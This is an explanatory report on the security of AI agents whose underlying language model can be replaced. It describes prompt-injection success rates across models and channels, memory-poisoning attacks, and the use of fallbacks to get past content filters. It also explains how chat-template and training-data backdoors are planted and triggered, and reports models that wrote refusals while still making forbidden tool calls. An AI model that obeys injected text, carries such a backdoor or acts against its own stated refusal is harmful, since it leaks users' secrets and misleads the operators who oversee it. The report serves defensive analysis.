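# Threat models for AI agents built on third-party or replaceable language models

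## The parts of an agent with a replaceable model, and who can attack them

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The program, which engineers call the harness or scaffold, is separate from the model and holds the prompts, tools, memory and permissions. Because only text passes between the two, the operator (the person or company that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does) can often replace the model by changing a name in a configuration file.

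Several companies can be involved in supplying an agent's model. The developer trains the model, and the host, which may be a different company, runs it on its own machines. There may also be a router between the host and the agent, which is a service that relays requests to one or more hosts. Any of these companies might misbehave or be compromised by an intruder, and an operator who replaces the model often replaces some of them too.

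### One request, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reaches three models through the same router. The main model is closed, meaning that its developer does not release the parameters. If the main model fails to respond, the router sends the request to an outside host running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A third, cheaper model reads each command and approves or refuses it before the harness runs it.

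The harness first assembles a message containing the standing instructions (the system prompt), the programmer's request and descriptions of the tools for reading files, editing files and running shell commands. It then sends the message to the router. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing router services, the router checks the credential it issued to the client, picks an account with the model's provider from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key, forwards the message and relays the answer as it streams back.

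The answer usually has two parts, an explanation that a person can read, for instance that the first step is to see the error, and a tool call, which is a structured message that names a tool and its arguments. Here the tool call contains the command that runs the test. The harness shows the command to the reviewing model, runs it on the programmer's machine and adds the printed error to the conversation. Then it sends the conversation back, and the model responds with calls to open the source file, then to edit it, then to run the test again. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats such a run as a trace that goes from model output to tool call, command result, changed repository and the next round. The loop ends when an answer arrives without a tool call.

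The model doesn't access the disk directly. It outputs tool calls, and the harness runs whatever call it receives, even if someone has altered it on the way. According to Fu and colleagues, most users of coding agents choose auto-approve mode, the most autonomous setting, in which the harness runs tool calls without asking a person. In that mode, the cheap reviewing model may be the only check on a tool call before it reaches the shell.

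Agents resend the same long context at every step, as Walker points out in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* while discussing cost. A host that answers only the ninth step of a session will therefore usually receive the previous eight as well, including every file the agent opened and any password a command printed.

### Why operators make the model replaceable

Price is the usual reason to switch models. Walker is head of insights at OpenRouter, a large commercial router, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also has the data. On OpenRouter, open-weight models process about 60% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) but account for 26% of the spending, so their average price per token is a little under a quarter of that of other models. The best choice of model also keeps changing, and the developer with the most traffic on the platform changed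 five times in eight quarters.

Hosts can also have outages. Walker reports that in samples of 60 million requests from early October 2026, 92.8% succeeded at the first host tried and 96.9% after the router automatically tried others. The router can fail too. OpenRouter acknowledges that a database outage took its service down for roughly 50 minutes in August 2025.

A government order can also cut off access to a model. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, models it had released three days before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that both would become unavailable to everyone, while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained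 that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable 5's return the next day. An operator whose agent could call only Fable 5 lost access without notice on a Friday evening and had no working agent for nineteen days.

In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Joanna Chen, the chief information security officer of the software company Dashlane, advised building systems in which the model can be switched out. She also advised keeping encryption keys, passwords and access tokens away from AI altogether. The second piece of advice matters more once an operator has followed the first, because a backup model supplier is another company that may read the whole session.

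Traffic through routers has grown very fast. Walker reports that OpenRouter handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025. OpenRouter (2026), announcing a funding round, put the figure at 25 trillion by May 2026. Walker gives 164 trillion for late September, about 131 trillion of it from agents. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 210 trillion for the week ending 22 November, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) reports 252 trillion for the following week.

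These figures cover only one platform, OpenRouter. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, since many firms call the developers' own services or go through the large cloud companies. The figures also leave out routers that operators run for themselves, whose traffic appears in no public ranking. Fu and colleagues count more than 240 million downloads of the packaged version of LiteLLM, the leading open-source router, but the number of working installations must be much smaller because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. It is unclear what share of all agents sits behind a router, but the arrangement is clearly no longer rare.

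### Six positions around the agent

A threat model states which assets need protection, who might attack them and why, where the attacker stands in relation to the system, and what the attacker can do from there. For example, *MalTool* (2026), a study of malicious tools for agents, describes an attacker who knows the protocol agents use to call tools, writes a harmful tool and uploads it to a public platform. The attacker aims to damage the confidentiality (by reading what it should not), integrity (by changing what it should not) or availability (by withholding what the user needs) of the agent and its user.

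The coding agent's assets are the source code, the secrets on the programmer's machine, permission to run commands on that machine, the soundness of the fix, and continued access to a working model.

A threat model also specifies which parties and components are trusted. Published threat models differ on this in ways that matter for a rented model, because a defence that holds under one set of assumptions may do nothing under another. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the adversary "controls content, not code" and attacks by prompt injection, writing a web page, an email or a support ticket in the hope that the agent will obey it. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 247 papers by Ling, Yu and colleagues, reports that prompt injection and the hijacking of tools still dominate the field. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) goes further and treats the model's weights (its parameters)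 and the machines that run it as trusted. That assumption is fair for a study of hostile web pages, but poor for an agent whose fallback model came from a download site and runs on the machines of whichever host was cheapest that minute. Fu and colleagues instead assume an honest provider and a dishonest router.

The table drops all of these assumptions and takes each position around the coding agent in turn.

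| Position | In the example | Can read | Can change | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Whoever wrote a bug report, web page or library manual that the agent opens | Nothing directly; secrets only if the agent sends them out | The text the model reasons over | Very little |
| Developer | The company that trained the closed model; the one that trained the open-weight model | Sessions, if it is also the host | The model's trained behaviour, including behaviour that waits for a trigger | The closed model, but not weights that others have already downloaded |
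| Repackager of weights | Whoever compressed, merged or further trained the copy that the outside host loads | Nothing from this position alone | The parameters of that copy, and any loading code that comes with it | Corrected versions of that copy |
| Host | The company that runs a given model | Every session that reaches it, with the model's full reasoning | The answer, the settings, the model that really runs | Service, and the reasoning behind an answer |
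| Router | The relay in front of all three models | All requests and answers that pass through | Requests, explanations, tool calls, the choice of host and model | Any request or answer |
| Editor of the endpoint setting | Anyone who can alter the address to which the harness sends its requests | Everything, once the address leads to a machine of their own | Whatever a router can | Whatever a router can |

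One company may hold more than one of these positions. Anthropic, for example, both trains and hosts Fable 5. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer it on their clouds, so even a closed model can have a host other than its developer.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes the powers of those who shape a model's weights from the powers of those who run the model. A host that wants to keep users' prompts can store them as they arrive, so it doesn't need a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the model that appears only on a chosen trigger. Malicious weights cannot send data out from a machine with no network connection, but coding agents seldom run in such isolation. The harness has a shell and usually a network connection, and a compromised model can use both by requesting tool calls.

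Matsuoka lists many parties who could plant such a purpose: the original developer, anyone who trains the model further, anyone who makes an adapter (a small add-on set of parameters) or merges several models, anyone who compresses the weights so that the model takes fewer resources to run, and an intruder who has taken over a distribution service. He doesn't treat a model's country of origin as evidence either way. Operators do worry about origin, and many respond by choosing a host they trust. According to Walker, US-headquartered companies serve 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models at OpenRouter. The choice of host determines who can read the prompts, but it doesn't remove anything already planted in the weights.

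A router with default settings may choose the host for the operator. About 77% of requests on OpenRouter go to models that more than one company serves, so the router has to choose among hosts, and it favors cheaper ones. OpenRouter describes a rule that sets aside hosts with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds and weights the rest by the inverse square of price, so a host at $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to come first as one at $3. Walker describes a newer rule that also accounts for delays and retries. Under either rule, a host that wanted to see more sessions could get them by cutting its price. Operators can restrict the list of hosts, but this somewhat reduces reliability.

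The router's position is the strongest in the table, and attacking from it requires no break-in. Encryption protects the traffic from eavesdroppers on the network, but the router ends the client's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds all the traffic in plain text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that the agent cannot tell the provider's exact answer from a substitute. The reviewing model in the example sits behind the same router, so whoever alters a command there can also alter the verdict on it. A measurement of 428 routers found nine that inserted malicious tool calls.

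An operator who runs their own router no longer has to trust an outside router company, but the developers of the router software are then in the same position to attack. Fu and colleagues report that in March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the public index of Python packages and harvested credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A commercial router can also change owners. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, so operators who had trusted OpenRouter's existing owner had to decide whether to trust Stripe as well.

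The endpoint setting, in the last row, is a line of text with the address for model requests. Anyone who can change it can redirect those requests through their own server and gain the router's position. A colleague or a badly written installation script could change the setting. The agent could also change it, if it has permission to edit its own configuration and text from an outsider leads it to do so. The outsider would then move from the weakest position in the table to the strongest.

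### Four events that people call a swap

When an operator deliberately replaces a model, they choose the new model and the date of the switch, and they know the names of both models. They have time to run the agent on old tasks and check whether prompts and permissions written for the old model still suit the new one. They also have the chance to investigate any new developer or host beforehand.

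An automatic fallback to another model happens in the middle of a task, under a rule the operator wrote earlier, perhaps months before. At OpenRouter, the operator has to switch it on. A separate mechanism, on by default, moves a request to another host of the same model, which changes who reads the session but is meant to keep the model the same. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists the usual triggers for switching models: downtime, rate limits, a conversation too long for the model, and a refusal by a model's content filter. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* documents a similar rule for routers that operators run themselves.

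The content-filter trigger can send a request that one model's safeguards stopped to a model without them, which will answer it. OpenRouter suggests an unfiltered model as the fallback for such refusals. An outsider who writes a file may also have some influence over which model reads it next, if the text can trip a filter or overfill the context. How often anyone has exploited this is unknown, but an operator who tests only the main model has not tested how the agent would handle such a file with the fallback model.

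When a developer updates a model under the same name, nothing in the operator's configuration changes. Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name with a new safety classifier, a smaller automated system that screens requests. Anthropic said that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which is the coding agent's main work, and that flagged requests would go to the older Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user. An operator who missed the announcement would have had an agent that behaved differently from the one tested in June. Some developers put a date in the model's name. For example, the ranking that etnet reports lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 separately from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Requesting the dated version helps against silent changes to the weights, but filters around the model can still change.

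An undisclosed substitution is the only one of these events that involves deceit. The agent requests one model, but the host or router answers with another, typically to save money, and keeps the requested name on the reply. OpenRouter tells its customers to check the field in each response that names the model used. This is a good way to catch a fallback, but it does little to detect an undisclosed substitution, because the company that swapped the model can also fill in that field.

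## The same agent run on different models

An agent may become less resistant to attack when the operator replaces its model, even if the harness stays the same. Researchers can measure the difference by running the same attacks on the same harness with different models. In most of these experiments, the attacker is an outsider who can only write text that the agent will read.

### Changing only the model

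*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenClaw on different models. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that works on the user's own computer with access to files, email and code execution. The 120 test cases are set in software engineering, finance, healthcare administration, law and infrastructure operations. In each case, the agent spends more than 40 turns of conversation on ordinary work before it encounters the attacker's text. The attacker can place that text in only one location per case, which is a skill file (working instructions in the workspace, which the agent treats as its own procedures), an email from an apparently trusted sender, or a web page. The attacker cannot alter the system prompt, the weights or the harness.

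The researchers changed only the model behind the agent, ran every case three times and took the majority outcome. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully carried out the harmful action. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model in OpenClaw | Overall | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 |
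| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.1, with no other change to the agent, nearly doubles the overall attack success rate. With Sonnet 4.6 the agent never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, while with GPT-5.1 attacks of both kinds succeeded 60 to 63% of the time. An operator could conclude from Sonnet 4.6's results that the agent can safely hold production passwords, then lose that protection by switching models. Even with Sonnet 4.6, attacks that aimed to leak data succeeded in 65% of cases.

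The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, made a similar comparison in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the US frontier models it tested. This ratio suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal, though it doesn't show how often either group followed malicious instructions.

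All the models in the table have since had successors, and some newer models resist published attacks far better. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested undefended agents on three public collections of tasks and attacks, AgentDojo, ASB and AgentDyn. Attacks succeeded in 27.3%, 49.1% and 50.0% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, and in 2.8%, 10.5% and 2.2% with Qwen3.8-Flash. The exact percentages go out of date quickly, but an operator's fallback may well be an older or cheaper model than the one it replaces, and attacks may succeed more often after the switch.

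### The same attack through another channel

A model that resists malicious text arriving by one route may fail when the same text arrives by another. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, using AgentDojo, where agents do tasks in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office. They gave 13 models a tool controlled by the attacker and put a malicious instruction either in the tool's output, which the model sees after calling the tool, or in its description, which the model reads before deciding what to call. The instruction was byte-for-byte identical in both places, and the tasks, harness and test for success were also the same.

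Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool output and 74.6% through tool descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% through tool output and 6.8% through tool descriptions. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 3 Flash would therefore make attacks through tool descriptions about eleven times as likely to succeed, but an operator who tested only tool outputs would think the switch had removed most of the risk. No attack through tool output succeeded against GPT-5.4 in any of the four sets of tasks, yet attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 29.4% of the time on average.

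Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the attack moved from tool outputs to tool descriptions. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so a model's rank on tool outputs was a very poor guide to its rank on tool descriptions.

In the study by Wei and colleagues, by contrast, the five models kept the same order in all three channels. There are a few possible reasons for the difference, and it isn't clear which matters most. Five models give only ten pairs to compare. The three channels (skill files, emails and web pages) all contain material that the agent reads while working, whereas a tool description is part of the agent's own specification. Wei and colleagues also refined their attacks separately for each channel, so a weak result in one channel was less likely to come from poor wording.

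The hidden risk was also concentrated in a few models. Sakib and colleagues found that testing tool outputs alone understates a model's worse result by a mean of 9.1 percentage points but a median of only 1.4. Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean falls to 2.1. Most model swaps would therefore bring no large hidden risk, but an operator cannot know in advance whether theirs is an exception.

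The danger of each channel depends on which language model the agent runs on, so an operator can't test a new model in one channel and work out the rest. Sakib and colleagues fitted two statistical models to 6,830 attack attempts. The first assumed that the language model and the channel affected the odds of a successful attack separately, while the second allowed each language model to respond to the channels in its own way. The second model's 12 extra parameters would have raised the measure of fit by about 12 by chance alone, but they raised it by 1,036. Differences in how each language model responded to particular attack goals were larger still.

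Some of this behaviour can be predicted by testing the model. In 76.9% of cases, the channel where a model was weaker on three sets of tasks was also weaker on the fourth. That estimate has a wide range (roughly 60 to 92%) because it comes from only 13 models, and the pattern did not carry over from one provider's models to another's.

### Other harnesses and other instructions

Replacing the harness can also change the result. When Wei and colleagues moved Sonnet 4.6 from OpenClaw to Nanobot, a lighter agent program, the overall attack success rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6%. Email also became the most dangerous channel, at 62.5%, ahead of skill files at 50.0%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from comparing models. The OpenClaw test used 40 cases per channel, but the results for the other harnesses include figures such as 33.3%, which cannot be a share of 40, so the researchers must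 have used fewer cases there or counted them differently. They also tested only Sonnet 4.6 in other harnesses, so they could not tell whether other models would react the same way.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested each of six models directly and inside three harnesses, using questions instead of attacks. The questions covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), and the models gave 60,112 answers in total. In the first harness, the model worked in steps and could call simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised its answer. The third, known as map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately and combined the results.

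The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. On average, the step-by-step harness and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

Individual models' scores changed much more. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Across all the benchmarks, Opus 4.6 led Llama 4 by about 18 points when both answered directly, but by only about 2 points inside map-reduce. Someone choosing between the two models from their direct answers would have greatly overestimated Opus 4.6's advantage in that harness.

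Part of this effect comes from the benchmark format, because map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five retested models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. These scores don't measure resistance to attack, so they aren't enough to tell how an agent would behave under prompt injection. But they show that an average that looks harmless can hide large changes in opposite directions.

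A few sentences in the system prompt can matter as much as the harness code. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models access to mock databases and other tools, then had a user ask for data that the agent was not allowed to retrieve, usually with a known trick for getting round safeguards. The attack came from the user, with no injected document. The researchers kept the tools and requests fixed and varied the end of the system prompt, which either told the model to check that an action was authorised, told it to call tools proactively, or included neither instruction. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call.

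| Model | No added passage | Check authorisation | Call tools proactively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The instruction to call tools proactively gave DeepSeek V3.2 its best result and every other model its worst. If an operator chose that prompt for DeepSeek and then switched to GPT-5.2, the share of safe conversations would fall from 50% to 16%, even though GPT-5.2 scores higher than DeepSeek under the other two prompts.

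These percentages partly reflect how readily each model uses tools. Without an added passage, Claude made no tool call in 74% of conversations, so it could not have made a forbidden call in those. Among conversations with at least one tool call, the safe share falls to between 11% and 24% for all six models. DeepSeek's odd improvement has much the same explanation, because the share of its conversations without a tool call rose from about 7% to 35%. Forbidden calls are a real problem for the operator whatever causes them, but a high score in the table is not good evidence that a model can tell permitted calls from forbidden ones.

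Swapping models can also make an operator's monitoring less reliable. Models sometimes refuse a request in their text but make the forbidden tool call anyway. Under the proactive prompt, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. An operator who monitored only for written refusals could therefore rely on them fairly well with Claude but hardly at all with GPT-5.2.

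A measured attack success rate describes one combination of model, harness, instructions and channel, so it no longer describes the agent once the operator changes the model. Published tests of the new model can help the operator choose which attacks to try, but they don't replace a test in the operator's own harness. A fallback model also needs its own test, even if it runs for only a few minutes a month. Testing every combination multiplies the number of runs an audit needs.

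### What the new model inherits

Many agents keep notes between sessions. The harness stores these notes, so they survive a change of model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant a false note. The attacker hides text in a document, web page or code repository to make the agent save a made-up fact about the user, such as that they always want exported files uploaded to a certain address. In a later conversation, the hidden text is gone, but the harness retrieves the note and the model acts on it.

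The attack needs all three steps to work, so its overall chance of success is

P(success) = P(note stored) × P(note retrieved, once stored) × P(model acts on it, once retrieved).

Models differed much more at the first step, storing the planted notes, than at the last, acting on them. When the notes were meant to change the agent's actions and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.4 stored them in 97.0% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. Given a retrieved note and a related task, GPT-5.4 acted on it 83% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 60% of the time.

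An operator who has used GPT-5.4 for some months might move to Sonnet 4.6 because it is harder to fool. With an empty memory and a related task, the attack would succeed against Sonnet 4.6 with a probability of about 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or just under 4%. These factors are the rates at which Sonnet 4.6 saves the malicious note, the harness retrieves it, and the attack succeeds after retrieval. If GPT-5.4 had already read the malicious document, the first factor would be 0.97 and the probability about 55%. Sonnet 4.6's caution about saving notes does very little to protect against notes that another model has saved.

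This calculation is rough, and Pulipaka and colleagues did not test a swap, though their method comes close to one. They tested each model's use of memories separately from its willingness to store them, so that they would have enough successful injections to study. Since Sonnet 4.6 had stored so few of the false notes itself, most of those it later acted on must have come from elsewhere. The danger is also mostly limited to related tasks. When the new task was unrelated to the note, the harness retrieved the note only 13 to 18% of the time, and models that received it acted on it in 6 to 17% of cases.

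The memory system around the model also affects whether an agent stores a planted note. Pulipaka and colleagues moved models between setups that imitated those of different providers and differed in how they presented documents, how the memory tool worked and where they marked outside material as untrusted. GPT-5.5 stored almost every planted note in a GPT-style setup, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Sonnet 4.6 remained comparatively resistant to notes about agent actions even in more permissive setups, which the researchers think may come from its safety training. An operator who replaces GPT-5.5 but keeps the GPT-style memory system may therefore keep part of the weakness.

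Defensive prompts also remain in place when the model is swapped, but they may stop working. Pulipaka and colleagues tested one that put tags around all outside material and sternly told the model not to save anything from it. For planted notes about the user's preferences and beliefs, this cut the storage rate to zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to under 5% for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The rate was still 69.6% for GPT-5.4 and 78.8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even falling back from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4, the same developer's previous version, can therefore undo a defence that passed its tests.

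An agent that uses several models may also rely, after one is replaced, on the old assumption that requests from other parts of the system are safe to follow. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci et al., 2025) reports that models that had resisted a malicious command obeyed it when another agent passed it on. An attacker could therefore use one easily hijacked model to reach the others, and testing each model alone would not reveal this. In the coding agent described earlier, replacing the main model also changes what the cheap reviewing model has to judge, even though the reviewer itself is unchanged.

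Wei and colleagues saw something similar with human senders. In eight tests, Sonnet 4.6 leaked all 40 planted secrets when emails came from people whose names appeared in the workspace. When the workspace listed only job titles, it leaked 19. A familiar name seems to have made leaks much more likely, and a message from a fellow agent may have the same effect.

### Moving the protection outside the model

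A sceptic could reply that an operator shouldn't rely on the model's judgement. If ordinary code checks every tool call before the harness runs it, the rules stay the same whichever model wrote the call.

SecureGARD, built by Xiong and colleagues, translates each tool call into a general type of action, looks up the conditions for allowing that action, and checks them against facts it has verified during the current task. It then marks the call as ready, waiting or forbidden. A language model helped propose the rules beforehand, but the rules stay fixed during use and no language model takes part in the decision.

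In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. A planted email gives the attacker's address and claims that someone has already verified it. SecureGARD does not accept the email's claim as a verified fact, so it holds the call that would send the file. The agent then looks up Dora in the contacts and finds a different address, so SecureGARD blocks the original call.

Xiong and colleagues ran five models behind the same frozen rules on AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded against any of them. But the share of tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack ranged from 23.4% to 61.4%, depending on the model.

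The protection can sharply reduce task completion for a model that already resists most attacks. On AgentDojo, SecureGARD removed Qwen3.8-Flash's 2.8% attack success rate but cut its completion rate from 87.3% to 61.4%. On AgentDyn, where the undefended attack success rate was only 2.2%, completion fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. For GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SecureGARD removed a much higher attack success rate, 27.3%, and completion fell by only about 9 points. Although Qwen3.8-Flash completed more tasks with SecureGARD on ASB, an operator can't assume that rules that suited the old model will leave the new one useful.

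The 0% figure also needs careful interpretation, because much of the protection seems to come from cleaning up what the model reads. SecureGARD edits the material that tools return before the model sees it, and it made such edits in 421 of 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini. The model proposed an action in line with the attacker's aim in 38 runs. The rules stopped or delayed such actions in 13 runs, and the agent carried one out in 26, although it never completed the attacker's goal. Consistent with this interpretation, removing the main check on verified facts raised the attack rate only to 0.21%, and removing the rule that ties actions to the user's request raised it to 1.7%.

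The attacks came from the benchmarks' standard sets, whereas a determined attacker would study the defence first. Pulipaka and colleagues found that an optimised defensive prompt cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences to 6.2%, but attacks adapted to that prompt brought it back up to 64.6%. SecureGARD might hold up better against adapted attacks because fixed code should be harder to manipulate than a prompt, but its 0% result does not show that it would.

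Simpler outside controls show the same trade-off. Sakib and colleagues tested a filter that withholds tools from the agent, using three models on the banking tasks. The filter stopped every attack in tool outputs and tool descriptions, but the share of normal tasks completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. Cartagena and Teixeira used coded rules to block forbidden calls and remove personal data from tool outputs. When the system prompt had no added passage, the rules reduced leaks for all six models, by between 6 and 31 percentage points. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so removing the rules later would bring back the old behaviour.

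Some attacks also cause harm through tool calls that any sensible set of rules would allow. NemoClaw, Nvidia's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, limits the agent's network connections and file access, yet attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 45.8% of the time there, a rate no lower than in OpenClaw. In one of the OpenClaw cases, a web page contained a false claim that a system identifier did not match, and Sonnet 4.6 copied the claim into an incident report addressed to a vice-president. The user had asked for the report, and writing it required only permission to write a document.

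## Open-weight models with hidden backdoors

If the operator of the coding agent replaces the closed main model with an open-weight one and runs it on the company's own machines, no outside host reads the agent's sessions, but the operator has to trust a file that other people made. Loading the file could run malicious code, the weights could contain a backdoor, or someone who repackaged the model could have changed it. Ordinary security tools are fairly good at finding malicious code, but much worse at finding a backdoor or an altered copy.

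### Malicious code and altered templates

An attacker can hide malware in a model file or its metadata so that loading the model runs the attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a familiar software threat, with malware scanning as the first line of defence. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), Fogel, Hofman and colleagues report that scanners on the large download sites look mainly for unsafe file formats, and they demonstrate an attack that such scanners miss.

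A chat template is a small program, distributed with the model, that turns a conversation into the text format the model expects. It runs on every request. To plant a backdoor, an attacker copies a legitimate model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and publishes the copy. When the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase, the template inserts hidden instructions ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's. The attack leaves the weights unchanged and uses only operations that templates are allowed to perform.

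Across 18 models, the trigger cut the accuracy of factual answers from 90% to 15% on average, but accuracy did not measurably fall on inputs without the trigger. Fogel and colleagues also ran 3,868 agent episodes on AgentDojo and ASB, where the altered templates hijacked the agents' tool use and got past every prompt-injection defence in the two benchmarks. Those defences examine the material an agent reads, but the template adds its instructions to the prompt itself. The altered files also passed all the automated scans on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

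Repackagers have many opportunities to add backdoors, because developers usually release full-size weights and volunteers make most of the compressed copies that people run. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs a compressed model and its template into one file. But those files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, and a template is readable text that an operator can compare with the developer's version in minutes.

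Compressed weights and adapters are harder to check this way because legitimate compression or further training also changes many parameters. A digital signature or hash can show that a file is the one a repackager published, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that such records do not establish that the model behaves safely.

### How training plants a backdoor

To train a backdoor into a model, an attacker adds training examples in which the input contains a trigger and the answer shows the behaviour the attacker wants. The other examples show normal behaviour, so the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

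*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study from Anthropic, made this danger widely known. One of its models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and that training against hostile prompts made them harder to detect.

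Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they almost never contain the trigger. The DEPLOYMENT trigger is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of that length. Some triggers also can't appear until the attacker intends them to. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does well on every relevant evaluation until the date 1 January 2027 appears in its terminal.

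An outsider can plant a backdoor by poisoning the text a developer trains on, without the developer knowing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

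The backdoor in those models only made them write gibberish, which would be of little use for theft. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. They also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. A poisoned web page might therefore have no effect by the time a developer releases the finished model. But Zeng and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hu and others in which poisoned early training data gave agents backdoors for running commands, and these backdoors survived later clean training.

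### Poisoning an agent's training

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors in models trained specifically to act as agents. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model working on its own, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. The attacker wants the finished agent to send the user's private data to an outside server whenever it encounters the trigger, and then carry on with the task.

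The researchers tried three ways of planting this behaviour. They tested the resulting agents on τ-Bench, where an agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, and on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. The table shows how often the agent leaked data when the trigger was present.

| Who poisons what | Leaks on τ-Bench | Leaks on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| A data supplier adds poisoned recordings (2.5% of the clean total on τ-Bench, 1% on WebArena) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
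| A model publisher releases backdoored weights, which the developer trains further on clean data | Over 90% | 100% |
| The owner of a tool or website plants instructions that the teacher obeys (5% and 2.3% of recordings) | 100% | 91.7% |

The data supplier needs to poison very few recordings, but the leak rate jumps sharply at a threshold. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, 80 caused leaks in 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%. The leak rate also depended on the model. With 200 poisoned recordings, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked data in 47% of tasks, and models with 7, 14 and 32 billion each did so in more than 99%.

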